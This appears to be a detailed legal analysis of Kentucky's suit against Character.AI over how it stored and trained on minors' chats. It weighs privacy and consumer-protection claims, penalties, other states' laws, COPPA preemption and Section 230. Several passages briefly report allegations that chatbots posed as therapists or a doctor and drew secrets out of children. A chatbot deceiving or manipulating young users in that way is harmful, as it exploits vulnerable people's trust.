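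The list also affects what an injunction could do. Kentucky's rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so an order against "further unlawful practices" (paragraph 139) would be too vague. A workable order might require the company to refuse accounts to anyone who enters an age under 13 unless a parent consents, and to delete the stored chats of those it has already let in.

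Coleman would be better off getting those terms into an injunction under the Consumer Protection Act. As he notes in paragraph 117, disobeying such an injunction carries a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. The Data Protection Act has no equivalent penalty, so he would have to rely on the court's general contempt power to enforce an order under Count III alone.

### What 1,000 children would be worth

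To illustrate the difference in money, suppose the company mishandled the data of 1,000 Kentucky children under 13 (an invented number), each child counts as one violation, and the judge awards the maximum for each violation.

| Claim | What Coleman must also show | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Count III as he wrote it | Nothing, because he asks for no penalty | $0 |
| Data Protection Act, after valid notice | The company knew the children were under 13, and all 1,000 violations continued uncured | 1,000 × $7,500 = $7.5 million |
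| Consumer Protection Act | All 1,000 violations were wilful | 1,000 × $2,000 = $2 million |

The Data Protection Act looks like the stronger statute, but a company would owe the full $7.5 million only if it received a letter naming the provisions at issue and then cured none of the 1,000 violations within 30 days. If it cured 900 in that time and the other 100 continued, the maximum would fall to $750,000. If it cured all of them and kept its promise not to repeat them, it would owe no penalty.

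The Consumer Protection Act has no comparable 30-day wait. It also covers teenagers and conduct going back to 2022, so Coleman would probably have many more violations to count. The penalty per violation is 3.75 times as large under the Data Protection Act, so the Consumer Protection Act would bring larger total penalties if it covered more than 3,750 violations for every 1,000 continued violations under the privacy law. The rough estimate of 28,000 Kentucky accounts with a declared age under 18 is well above 3,750. At one wilful violation per account, the maximum would be $56 million, though Coleman would have to prove that the company wronged every one of those users.

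These totals depend on what counts as one violation, which KRS 367.3627 doesn't define. Coleman doesn't propose a unit for either Act. If a court counted every chat, and each of the 1,000 children had 50 chats, there would be 50,000 violations, and the maximum would be $375 million under the Data Protection Act or $100 million under the Consumer Protection Act. If it counted all of the company's handling of children's data as one violation, the maximum would be $7,500 or $2,000. Counting by child is a sensible middle course, because the duty to get a parent's consent applies separately to each child. Both statutes set only a maximum for each violation, so a judge who thought the total absurd could also award less per violation.

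## Which other laws reach the same conversations?

Attorney General Coleman could lose Count III and still win on another claim about the same chats. In Count II he challenges the company's handling of children's data under the Consumer Protection Act, which has no age limit and no cure period. Count IV, under two narrower privacy statutes and the state constitution, is much weaker. Several other states have privacy laws that would have suited his facts better than Kentucky's, mainly because they protect teenagers.

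### When is a use of data unfair?

Kentucky's Consumer Protection Act prohibits unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices in trade or commerce. Its *Unlawful acts* section (Kentucky Revised Statutes 367.170, 2023) defines "unfair" as unconscionable. That helps Character.AI, which can argue that careless or greedy handling of data is not unconscionable.

Kentucky Attorney General Coleman pleads several tests of unfairness at once. In paragraph 133, he calls the company's use of children's chats "immoral, unethical, oppressive, and unscrupulous" and says it offends public policy and causes substantial injury that countervailing benefits do not outweigh. In paragraph 134, he adds that the practice was unconscionable. The language about ethics and public policy goes back to a test the FTC developed in the 1960s for cigarette advertising. The language about injury and benefits resembles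 the narrower test Congress wrote for the FTC in 1994, which also requires that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. Coleman pleads that requirement in Count I but doesn't repeat it in Count II.

Kentucky's higher courts have not settled how these tests apply to personal data. They have explained unconscionability mostly in contract disputes. In *Conseco Finance v. Wilder* (2001), for example, the Court of Appeals distinguished oppressive and unfairly surprising terms from an ordinary bad bargain. In *Capitol Cadillac v. Roberts* (1991), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that incompetent performance of a contract does not violate the Act unless it involves some intentional or grossly negligent conduct. But Kentucky courts also read the Act broadly. The Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) let Coleman's suit against TikTok proceed on allegations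 of substantial injury, a lack of countervailing benefits and consumer impact. The order did not discuss the word "unconscionable".

Injury is the hardest element to prove when the claim rests only on how the company handled data. Suppose a 14-year-old tells a character about her parents' divorce, and the company stores the chat and trains on it. Nobody leaks the chat, and the model can't repeat it. The company would ask what she has lost. Coleman could answer that she lost control over a secret she would not knowingly have given to a business, but a judge might find that loss too abstract to count as a substantial injury.

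The attorney general has a better answer if he connects the company's use of children's data to the chatbots' design. He alleges that the company used children's disclosures and behaviour to improve the product that was drawing them in. If he can show that this training made the chatbots harder to leave, the injury would include the extra hours and dependence as well as the loss of privacy. He would need evidence from inside the company, such as a test showing that minors stayed longer with a model after fine-tuning than before. The public complaint describes no such test.

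The company can point to real benefits, since users get better replies and stored conversations help staff find dangerous characters and notice users who talk about suicide. But Coleman doesn't have to show that all storage was harmful. He could focus on the training on minors' chats, which may have added little benefit when the company also had a great many adults' chats to use.

The closest federal precedent is probably the FTC and Justice Department's 2023 case against Amazon over its Alexa voice assistant. They accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and failing to delete them when parents asked, and the FTC objected to Amazon's use of the recordings to improve its software. Amazon settled for $25 million, so no court decided whether the practices were unlawful, and the case also relied on COPPA. Still, it shows that a regulator can treat storing children's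 speech for a long time as a harm without waiting for a leak.

### What does Coleman avoid by using Count II?

The Consumer Protection Act protects people of any age, so Coleman can use his evidence about teenagers, which is most of his evidence about young people. Age still matters, because a court is more likely to find it unconscionable to draw secrets out of a child than out of an adult, but the Act has no cutoff at 13.

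He also doesn't have to show that the company knew any particular user's age. In paragraph 130, he alleges that the defendants knew their design would attract children under 13. That general knowledge probably doesn't make any user a known child under the Data Protection Act. But it could be quite damaging in an unfairness case, because it suggests that the company expected children and built the product in a way that would get them to confide in it. Under *Capitol Cadillac*, he may still need to prove intention or gross negligence, but he can prove it about the company's conduct as a whole.

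Kentucky requires 30 days' notice only before an action under the Consumer Data Protection Act, so the company has no statutory right to cure the violations in Count II.

Coleman is also better placed than the families to sue under the Consumer Protection Act because, as attorney general, he does not have to meet its requirements for private plaintiffs. A private plaintiff must have bought or leased goods or services, mainly for personal, family or household use, and lost money or property as a result. A child who used the free version did not buy or lease anything.

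The word "unconscionable" gives a company little guidance. A programmer can write code that blocks an account until a parent consents, but it is much harder to write code that stops a character from being unconscionably effective at getting a lonely teenager to talk. Judge Shepherd could solve part of this problem with an injunction that specifies which ages, chats and uses it covers.

### Could training on the chats be deceptive?

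Coleman treats the training as deception in Count I. Paragraph 122 refers to "user data" in general, so it is one of the few data allegations that also cover adults. In paragraph 123, he accuses the defendants of concealing material facts about children's data.

A business can deceive people by leaving something out, but Coleman must show that the omission was material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers, as he alleges in paragraph 125. The FTC judges a practice aimed at a particular group from the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group. If a Kentucky court did the same, it might ask what a typical 13-year-old understood when she sent a message. She probably knew that the chatbot would use the message to answer her, but she is much less likely to have expected it to become training material.

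Materiality is harder to assume, because some teenagers wouldn't care about training, while others would stop using the service or at least their real names. Coleman could test this by showing one group of parents and teenagers the original sign-up page and a similar group the same page with a plain sentence about training, then comparing how many sign up and what they say they would be willing to discuss. A large difference would be good evidence that the missing sentence mattered.

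The FTC has dealt with something close to "retroactively repurposing" data. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, of promising not to share customers' information without consent and then renting it to marketers. The information included the ages and sexes of customers' children. Gateway later rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had already collected, which the FTC called an unfair practice, and the company settled. The comparison would be strong if Character Technologies had promised not to train on chats or had disclosed only other uses, but much weaker if its policy had mentioned training from the start.

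That makes Count II safer than this part of Count I. A clear enough disclosure would defeat the claim that the company concealed its training, but not necessarily the claim that it acted unconscionably, because a ten-year-old can't understand much of a privacy policy, even an honest one.

### Can Coleman use the Data Protection Act as evidence?

In paragraph 127, Coleman alleges that the company's conduct violates Kentucky's public policy "as reflected in state and federal law", including the statutes he cites in Counts III and IV. This would let him use the Data Protection Act in a claim under the Consumer Protection Act. He uses federal law similarly in paragraph 49, saying he refers to federal statutes only to show the duties and standards behind his state claims.

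The Data Protection Act doesn't expressly forbid Attorney General Coleman from treating a data violation as an unfair practice. It provides that nothing in the Act "or any other law, regulation, or the equivalent" creates a private right to sue over violations of the Act. That would stop a parent from relabelling a data violation as an unfair practice, but Coleman is not a private plaintiff, and the Act gives him exclusive authority to enforce it.

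The company has a better argument based on the cure period, which lawmakers presumably meant to have some effect. If Coleman could prove a violation of the Data Protection Act and collect penalties for it under the Consumer Protection Act, he would never have to send the notice, and companies would lose the chance to correct their mistakes.

Other Kentucky laws support the company on this point. *Violation as unfair or deceptive trade practice* (Kentucky Revised Statutes, 2025) expressly makes a breach of the telemarketing rules a violation of KRS 367.170. The index to the same chapter, which the Kentucky General Assembly updated in July 2026, shows similar provisions for loan brokers and adjusters. The Data Protection Act is also in that chapter, but its enforcement section has no such provision, so a violation of it is probably not an automatic violation of the Consumer Protection Act.

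Coleman can still make the more modest argument that the Act shows what Kentucky's lawmakers consider acceptable. Congress set a similar limit for the FTC in 1994, allowing it to treat public policy as evidence of unfairness but not as the primary basis for finding it. The fairest reading of paragraph 127 seems to be that it makes this more modest argument. Coleman would have to prove the injury and the unconscionable conduct separately, and the privacy law would only help explain why a court should take them seriously.

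The Act is weak evidence that conduct it prohibits was already unconscionable in 2023, because lawmakers decided in 2024 to give businesses until 2026 to comply. Lawmakers also gave teenagers no special protection, so the company could say that Kentucky's public policy is to treat a 15-year-old's chats like an adult's. Coleman would do better to rely on the Act only for younger children and to prove the harm to teenagers from the facts.

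### Do the two statutes in Count IV fit?

Coleman bases Count IV partly on KRS 365.732 and KRS 365.734. The Kentucky Cancer Registry's *Kentucky Statutes Regarding Records Containing Personally Identifiable Information* lists the first as a law on notifying people of computer security breaches and the second as a law on cloud providers' use of student information. Both come from a Kentucky General Assembly bill, *An Act relating to the security of personal information* (2014). Neither obviously applies to a child chatting with Character.AI at home.

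Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Notification to affected persons of computer security breach* (2024), the current version of KRS 365.732, concerns what a business must do after an unauthorised person obtains its data. To use it, Coleman would need to show that:

- someone acquired unencrypted personal information from the company without authority;
- the information included a person's name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, or a financial account number with any code needed to use it;
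- the breach caused identity theft or fraud, or gave the company reason to believe that it had or would; and
- the company failed to notify the Kentuckians affected without unreasonable delay.

The public complaint alleges none of this. A child's private conversations, however long, would not meet the definition of personally identifiable information unless they also contained one of those numbers with the child's name. A subscriber's payment details might meet it, but Coleman doesn't say that anyone stole them.

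Coleman alleges instead that the company lacked "sufficient security controls". KRS 365.732 requires notice but sets no security standard. The Data Protection Act does require reasonable security, so this allegation would fit better in Count III, but he doesn't make it there.

KRS 365.734 protects students of any age through twelfth grade and mentions parents' permission, but it applies only to a cloud computing service that a company markets and designs to give an "educational institution" access to online resources. Coleman would need evidence that Character Technologies offered its service to schools that way. A student's use of the app on her phone during lunch would not be enough, and neither, probably, would a teacher's suggestion to use it for a history lesson without any arrangement with the company.

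Even if a school were involved, Character.AI could argue that it was allowed to train on student data. Kentucky law lets a provider process that data for "providing, improving, developing, or maintaining the integrity of" its service without asking a parent, and fine-tuning a chatbot seems to count as improving it. Coleman could respond that a later sentence prohibits processing student data "for any commercial purpose", and that training a model to sell more subscriptions is commercial. A court would have to reconcile the two provisions, since nearly every improvement to a paid product has a commercial purpose.

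Coleman asks for civil penalties in Count IV, but the 2014 bill set none for violating either section. His paragraph about what "prudent designers and operators" would have foreseen uses the language of a claim about a dangerous product and doesn't fill any of these gaps.

### Does the state constitution bind a private company?

The rest of Count IV relies on sections 1 and 10 of the Kentucky Constitution, which mainly limit what the state can do to people. Section 1 lists inherent rights, such as liberty and the pursuit of safety and happiness, and section 10 prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Both are in the state's Bill of Rights, which section 26 places beyond "the general powers of government". Kentucky's best-known constitutional privacy decision, *Commonwealth v. Wasson* (1992), also limited the state's power by striking down a criminal law.

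The only case Coleman cites for the constitutional claim is *Kentucky New Era v. City of Hopkinsville* (2013). A newspaper had asked the city for police records, and the city blacked out details such as home addresses, telephone numbers and Social Security numbers before releasing them. The Kentucky Supreme Court upheld those redactions under the privacy exemption in the state's Open Records Act. The decision helps show that Kentuckians have a strong interest in keeping personal details private, but it concerned a government's release of its own records and imposed no constitutional duty on a business.

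California's constitution names privacy as a right, and the state's Supreme Court held in *Hill v. NCAA* (1994) that people can enforce it against private organisations. None of the authorities Coleman cites establishes this for Kentucky. He would need to show that Character Technologies acted for the state or with its help, and he doesn't allege either. Kentucky's common law lets individuals sue private parties for intruding on their privacy, but he doesn't plead that claim.

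Counts II and III contain nearly all the useful facts in Count IV, so he would lose little if the judge dismissed it.

### What would the company have to give back?

In Count V, the unjust enrichment claim, Coleman asks the court to make the defendants disgorge, or surrender, what they gained from minors' data and subscription fees. Kentucky courts generally require three things for such a claim: the plaintiff gave the defendant a benefit at the plaintiff's own expense, the defendant appreciated it, and it would be inequitable for the defendant to keep it without paying. The state is suing, but Kentucky residents gave the benefit, so the company can argue that the claim belongs to the residents. Coleman relies on his authority to sue on their behalf.

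The fees are easy to calculate, since a teenager who subscribed for a year at $9.99 a month paid $119.88. It is almost impossible to put a value on her chats, because one person's conversations change a model only slightly and the company earned no separate sum from them. Coleman would have to estimate how much the data of all Kentucky minors added to the company's revenue, including any payment from Google that reflected a better model.

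Money may also be the wrong remedy for training a model on children's conversations. In 2022 the FTC settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected data from young children without proper parental consent. WW had to pay a $1.5 million penalty and destroy any algorithms built with that data. Coleman asks for "all proceeds" but not for the deletion of any model. If he wins only money, Character.AI could pay it and keep using any model trained on the conversations.

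### What have other states chosen?

Kentucky's lawmakers made several choices that limit Count III, and other states chose differently. The table compares six states' general privacy laws on the points that matter most here. The Connecticut row includes amendments that took effect on 1 July 2026.

| State | Special protection at 13–17? | What must the company know about age? | Which health data is sensitive? | Right to cure? |
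|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | No | "Known child", undefined | A diagnosis | 30 days, permanent |
| Virginia | No general category | "Known child", undefined | A diagnosis | 30 days, permanent |
| Texas | No | Actual knowledge or wilful disregard | A diagnosis | 30 days, permanent |
| Colorado | Yes, since October 2025 | Actual knowledge or wilful disregard for minors | A condition or diagnosis | General right ended in January 2025 |
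| Connecticut | Yes, since October 2024 | Actual knowledge or wilful disregard for minors | A condition, diagnosis, disability or treatment | No guaranteed right since 2025 |
| Maryland | Yes, against data sales and targeted advertising | Knew or should have known | Data used to identify health status | At the state's discretion until April 2027 |

Virginia, whose law was the model for Kentucky's, has since added a daily time limit on social media for under-16s. NetChoice, a technology trade group, has challenged the limit in court. Even if the limit survives, it restricts hours of use and wouldn't govern how a chatbot company handles stored conversations.

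Kentucky could have settled the argument about knowledge with a short definition like the one in Texas's law, where a "known child" is one whose age the company knows or wilfully disregards. Under that definition, Coleman would still have to prove that Character.AI deliberately avoided the truth about a child's age, but he would not have to persuade a judge that doing so counts as knowledge.

Colorado's and Connecticut's laws would help him most with teenagers who gave their real ages. Both require companies to use reasonable care to avoid certain heightened risks to users under 18 from their online services. They also restrict design features that significantly increase or extend a minor's use. Their rules on using data for new purposes refer to what the company disclosed when it collected the minor's data, so a company could not simply add "training" to its policy later and apply it to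 old chats. Kentucky's rule on new purposes does not specify when the disclosure must have been made.

Imagine a 15-year-old who entered her true birthdate and told a character in November 2025 that she had been having panic attacks. In Kentucky, her message is probably ordinary personal data, because she hasn't mentioned a diagnosis. In Colorado it may well reveal a health condition, and she is also a known minor. If the company wanted to train on her chat for an undisclosed and incompatible purpose, it would need her consent. She would be protected for both what she said and how old she was, and either would be enough. (The state would still have to enforce the law, because Colorado doesn't let her sue under it.)

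Maryland's law has a stricter necessity requirement. A company may collect or process sensitive data only when strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer has asked for, even with the consumer's consent. Sensitive data includes the data of any child the company knows or has reason to know is under 13. That would help with a child such as Ruth, who claimed to be 21 and then mentioned sixth grade, especially if software had flagged her account. For older teenagers, though, Maryland's "should have known" standard applies only to selling data and targeted advertising, and Coleman accuses the company of neither.

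Since July 2026, Connecticut has also required a company's privacy notice to disclose whether it collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models. A similar rule in Kentucky would make the allegation in paragraph 123 much easier to prove or disprove. It wouldn't stop the training, and few children would read the notice.

### Who else has pursued the company over data?

In December 2024, before Kentucky brought its claim, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced investigations of Character.AI and 14 other companies under the state's privacy law and its Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act. The second law bars certain online services from sharing or selling a known minor's personal information without a parent's permission, and it covers users up to 17.

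Paxton opened another investigation in August 2025 into whether Character.AI and Meta had misled children by presenting chatbots as mental health tools. He also raised the concern that the services promised confidentiality while their terms allowed them to log conversations and use them for advertising and to develop algorithms. If Character.AI's chatbots made such promises, a deception theory based on them would be stronger than Coleman's, because a specific promise could be compared with a specific practice. For example, a character's statement to a child that "this stays between us" would be false if the company kept the chat and trained on it.

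The Kentucky Attorney General cites press coverage of the August investigation in paragraph 119, where he refers to "public enforcement actions" that have exposed the company's conduct. An investigation is a demand for information, so it doesn't prove that the company broke Texas law. Bloomberg Government reports that state attorneys general had pressed chatbot companies through letters and inquiries before Coleman sued.

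In September 2025, the FTC also ordered Character Technologies and six other companies to explain how they run companion chatbots, including how they use and share personal information from conversations. The inquiry is a study, so the FTC is not accusing the companies of breaking the law, but it can use what it learns in later cases.

### Do chatbot laws protect the chats?

The early chatbot laws were mostly about safety. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial when a reasonable person might be misled. Operators must also have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and, every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The main data rule is that annual reports on crisis referrals must not contain users' personal information, so an operator could comply with all of these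 requirements and still train a model on a child's chats.

New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, similarly requires companies to have a way to detect and respond to signs of suicide or self-harm, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. These duties may lead companies to analyse more of what users write, and the law doesn't limit how long companies can keep the messages.

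A separate New York statute, the Child Data Protection Act, does much more for privacy. In force since June 2025, it covers users under 18 when the operator actually knows they are minors or the service is primarily directed to minors. For teenagers, the company needs informed consent unless the processing is strictly necessary for a permitted purpose, such as providing the service the teenager requested or running the business internally. The law excludes research and development from internal operations, so a company cannot argue that fine-tuning is just an ordinary part of running a chatbot business.

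More recent chatbot laws focus more on data. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 enacted laws in 15 states and includes categories for limits on training, on collection and on sharing chat logs. Utah's law on mental health chatbots, for example, restricts both sharing chat logs for advertising and placing advertisements in the chats. California may go further. Bloomberg Government described a draft ballot measure, reportedly a compromise between OpenAI and Common Sense Media, that would have limited the sale of minors' data.

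Kentucky is not among the 15 states, though its House came close with a bill that originally covered both social media and AI companion platforms, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 227* (2026). The bill would have stopped those platforms from keeping children's accounts without verifiable parental consent and allowed individuals to sue, according to LegiList's *HB 227* (2026).

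Coleman supported the bill, and a senior lawyer from his office testified for it on 18 February. The House passed it unanimously on 9 March, according to Kentucky Lantern's *KY bill regulating kids’ social media had bipartisan support, AG backing* (2026), but it died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Matt Lockett, said Meta's lobbying had intensified after the House vote. Senator Lindsey Tichenor attributed the delay to the need to deliberate over a complex subject. Lockett plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

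Another proposal dealt more directly with sensitive conversations. LegiList's *HB 641* (2026) describes rules, much like Utah's, for how suppliers of mental health chatbots handle identifiable health information. The last action listed is the bill's referral to a House committee on 23 February. It would have been hard to tell whether the bill covered Character.AI, because a service marketed as entertainment may host thousands of characters presented as therapists.

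### Which rule covers the most?

Of the laws Coleman uses, the Consumer Protection Act's ban on unfair practices covers by far the most of his complaint. It can reach the characters' design, the storage and the training, for users of every age and for the whole period since 2022. It also covers the child who lied about her birthdate, without requiring proof that anyone at the company noticed. Count II is therefore the more important privacy claim, even though Count III's heading names the privacy law.

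That breadth makes the claim harder to prove. Coleman must convince a court that what happened to the data was unconscionable and caused real injury, whereas under a rule like Colorado's or New York's he could often win by showing that a known 15-year-old never consented to the training. For users who gave their true ages, I think a rule like New York's would have been the best fit, because it would cover every Kentucky account still in use or in storage whose user gave an age under 18. Kentucky's rule for known children covers only the users in that group who are under 13.

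New York's rule would also usually not protect teenagers who claimed to be adults, unless the service was primarily directed to minors. Maryland's "should have known" standard would cover more of them if lawmakers extended it beyond sales and advertising to training. None of the six general privacy laws in the table combines that standard with a full set of limits on using teenagers' chats.

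## What defences are open, and what has the court decided?

By early December 2026, no ruling had been reported in Coleman's suit, and no defendant had publicly set out a legal defence to Count III. Technology companies' usual defences against states look weaker against a claim about stored chats than against a claim about what a chatbot said. The two founders are in a much better position than the company.

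### From the summonses to the bankruptcy

The Franklin Circuit clerk issued summonses on 8 January 2026, the day the Kentucky Attorney General sued. The Attorney General asked to serve the company by three methods and used the Secretary of State's office as one way to reach the founders in California. The spaces for proof of delivery are blank on the public copies, as expected for newly issued summonses.

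Each defendant had 20 days from delivery to respond. No public report describes an answer, a motion to dismiss, a default judgment, a move to federal court or a decision by Judge Shepherd, though the docket may hold unreported routine filings. The last known step is the unredacted complaint of 7 October. The company's bankruptcy five days later raised the question of whether the suit can continue.

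Negotiations may partly explain the apparent lack of activity in the case. According to Bot Mutiny, the states said in their bankruptcy notice that they had negotiated with the company to resolve their concerns but "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy. It is unclear from that account whether Coleman and the company had paused the Kentucky case during the talks.

Kentucky courts can also be slow. Coleman sued TikTok on 8 October 2024, and TikTok moved to dismiss on 13 January 2025. The Scott Circuit Court heard arguments in May 2025 and ruled on 20 February 2026, more than 13 months after the motion. At that pace, a motion to dismiss filed by Character Technologies in February 2026 would still have been undecided when the company went bankrupt.

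### What the defendants have said

Character.AI's main public response is the statement it gave the Kentucky Lantern in January. The company said it was reviewing the allegations, had invested significantly in safety features for minors and would "continue to defend our technology". It also said it had gone further than the law requires, referring to its decision to end open-ended chats for minors, but that doesn't answer a complaint about the chats they had already written. The statement did not address stored chats, parental consent or training.

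The company has said little since then. It declined to comment on pending litigation when Pennsylvania sued it in May over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a doctor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). It did not immediately respond when Horwitz asked about the unredacted Kentucky complaint in October.

Neither founder is reported to have commented on the Kentucky suit. Google, which employs both men again, is not a defendant, so its denial that it played any role in developing Character.AI's products is not a defence in this case. Google would presumably repeat the denial if Coleman tried to add the company as a defendant.

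### The nearest Kentucky ruling

The TikTok order is the best local guide to how a judge might treat the defences. Judge Kathryn Gabhart of the Scott Circuit Court refused to dismiss Coleman's suit, in which he alleges that TikTok designed its app to keep young people using it and misled the public about safety. She rejected TikTok's arguments on jurisdiction, Section 230 and the First Amendment.

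Judge Shepherd doesn't have to follow the order of Gabhart, another trial judge. Gabhart also had to assume that Coleman's allegations were true, and under Kentucky's rules she could dismiss a claim only if no provable set of facts would entitle him to win. That standard would help Coleman against Character Technologies wherever they dispute the facts. It would help him less with the missing 30-day notice, which Dolen and Pinto also noticed, or with the doubt about whether there is a live controversy, because both are legal objections to Count III itself.

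The order doesn't discuss COPPA, the Data Protection Act or the liability of individuals. It does address deception, but the two complaints differ on that point. TikTok argued that Coleman had to plead deception in the detail that Kentucky requires for fraud. Gabhart declined to impose that standard, but she added that Coleman had identified specific statements by executives and explained why they were misleading. In the Character.AI complaint, the allegations about concealed training (paragraphs 122 and 123) identify no statement, date or privacy policy. Character.AI could fairly argue that these allegations would fail the fraud standard, which the TikTok complaint met.

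### Could the company have moved the case to federal court?

A defendant can move a case from state to federal court (removal) if the case could have been filed in federal court. Companies often prefer federal judges when a state's own attorney general sues them. The deadline for removal is 30 days from formal service, so it probably passed in early 2026 for any defendant Coleman served promptly.

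Removal to federal court would probably have failed anyway. Federal courts can hear many disputes between citizens of different states, but a state does not count as a citizen under that rule. In *Mississippi v. AU Optronics* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a suit brought by a state alone on behalf of its residents is not a mass action under federal law. The remaining argument for removal is that the case depends on federal law.

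The Kentucky Attorney General tried to block that argument in paragraphs 47 to 49. He disclaims any federal claim and says the case does not "turn on the necessary interpretation of federal law". This is an overstatement for Count III, because the Data Protection Act borrows COPPA's consent rules for known children. A judge could not decide whether the company had obtained proper parental consent without interpreting COPPA.

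But interpreting a federal law is not enough to put a case in federal court. Under *Gunn v. Minton* (2013), a state claim belongs there only if it meets four conditions:

1. It necessarily raises a federal issue. Count III probably does.
2. The parties actually dispute that issue. They may not, because the company has never publicly claimed to have parents' consent, and the real argument is likely to be about which children it "knew", a word in Kentucky's own statute.
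3. The issue is important to the federal system as a whole, and not only to these parties. How one company handled Kentucky children's chats is unlikely to qualify.
4. A federal court could take the case without upsetting the balance between state and federal courts. Taking it would mean pulling in a large number of state suits that borrow federal standards.

A recent case supports Coleman's side of this argument. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2026, and one of its ten counts treated COPPA violations as violations of the state's consumer-protection law, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The case reached a federal court in Fort Pierce, and Florida asked Judge Aileen Cannon to return it to Highlands County, according to Breckenridge's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen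 Cannon* (2026). In September the federal court sent it back because it lacked jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Florida relied on COPPA more openly than Coleman does, so his claim should be easier to keep in state court.

Coleman could have sued under COPPA, which state attorneys general can enforce only in federal court. By staying in state court, he gave up COPPA's rule for services directed to children, which probably has no equivalent in Kentucky's Act.

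### Does COPPA block the state's claim?

The defendants could also argue that COPPA preempts Kentucky's claim, meaning that the federal law overrides the state law. Under 15 U.S.C. 6502(d), a state may not impose liability on an online operator for activities COPPA covers if that liability is "inconsistent with the treatment of those activities or actions" under COPPA. No defendant has publicly raised this defence in the Kentucky case.

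The company would argue that Congress chose who could enforce children's privacy rules (the FTC, and the states in federal court) and what remedies they could seek. Kentucky has added its own penalties and enforces them in its own courts. A federal judge in South Carolina accepted a similar argument in *Manigault-Johnson v. Google* (2019), dismissing parents' state-law claims as an attempt to enforce COPPA privately.

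The best reply comes from *Jones v. Google*, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in its final form in 2023. Children had sued Google and several YouTube channel owners under state law, alleging that the companies tracked them for advertising without their parents' consent. The trial judge found the claims preempted because they covered the same conduct as COPPA. The appeals court reversed. It read "inconsistent" to mean state rules that contradict COPPA or obstruct its purposes, and held that a state may provide its own remedy for conduct COPPA already forbids. The FTC had filed a brief taking the same view. In August 2025, Google agreed to pay $30 million to settle.

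*Jones* doesn't bind a Kentucky court, but its reasoning fits Count III closely. It is hard to see how a state duty to obey COPPA could be inconsistent with COPPA. Coleman is also in a better position than the families in *Jones*, because Congress gave attorneys general, but not private plaintiffs, a role in enforcing COPPA.

The Florida ruling has limited bearing here. Mealey's reports that the judge rejected "complete preemption", a rare doctrine under which a federal law displaces state claims so thoroughly that they count as federal claims from the start. That doctrine determines which court hears the case, so OpenAI can still argue in Florida state court that COPPA overrides the state's claim, and Character Technologies could make the same argument to Judge Shepherd.

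Preemption could matter more if Coleman asked for a broad reading of "known child". If Kentucky held a general-audience service liable because it should have known a user's age, the company could argue that the state was punishing conduct that Congress chose to leave alone when it required actual knowledge. Coleman might answer that a stricter state rule supplements COPPA without contradicting it, and *Jones* gives him some support. But a judge could avoid the question by reading "known" to require actual knowledge, as COPPA does. The preemption defence is therefore unlikely to defeat Count III, but it may narrow the claim.

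The preemption defence is even weaker against the part of Count II that concerns teenagers. The preemption clause covers activities described in COPPA, and COPPA's consent rules concern children under 13. Congress's silence about teenagers is weak evidence that it meant to stop states from protecting them, though the company could argue that Congress deliberately left them free to decide for themselves.

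### Does the federal campaign against state AI laws matter?

On 11 December 2025, four weeks before Coleman sued, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state regulation of AI. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws, and asked for a proposal for a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws. The White House sent recommendations to Congress in March 2026.

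An executive order gives Character Technologies little to use in court, because it directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute. The Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that Kentucky's law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, or Congress would have to pass a new law overriding it.

Count III is also an unlikely target. The Data Protection Act applies to supermarket loyalty schemes as well as chatbots, and it doesn't regulate what a model may say. The order singled out laws that require AI models to alter truthful output or developers to disclose information, and its proposed federal statute would not override child-safety protections. The March recommendations likewise left states room to enforce general laws protecting children and consumers. The campaign has not stopped states from suing AI companies. They had filed eight suits against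 OpenAI by October 2026.

A future federal law could still change the legal position if Congress defined "AI law" broadly enough to cover any state rule as applied to a model's training data. The wording would matter because the Kentucky Act's new-purpose rule is a general privacy rule that could in practice limit how companies train models.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can generally sue the user but not the forum.

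The Kentucky Attorney General argues in paragraph 50 that Section 230 doesn't apply because the chatbots' words are the defendants' own content. He says the defendants control the model's architecture, training and safety filters, and that harmful dialogue "originates from Defendants' own system and training". He cites a *Harvard Law Review* article, which says only that Section 230 "likely" doesn't protect AI-generated content.

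The company has a partial defence under Section 230 because users write many of the characters' names, descriptions and sample dialogue. It described its characters as user-created when responding to Pennsylvania's suit, Bloomberg Government reports. But a service loses Section 230 protection for content it helped to develop. Under *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), decided by the federal appeals court covering Kentucky, the test is whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. When a user creates a persona by writing "a kind older brother who likes football", the company's model still writes all of the character's replies. The company also chose not to rely on Section 230 when it first asked a court to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, which suggests that its lawyers had doubts about the defence.

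None of this should matter much to Count III. A child's message is information that someone else provided, but Coleman wants to hold the company liable for collecting and processing it without a parent's consent, not for publishing it. The company could violate the duty to get consent even if only its computers ever read the message, and it could comply without removing or editing anyone's content.

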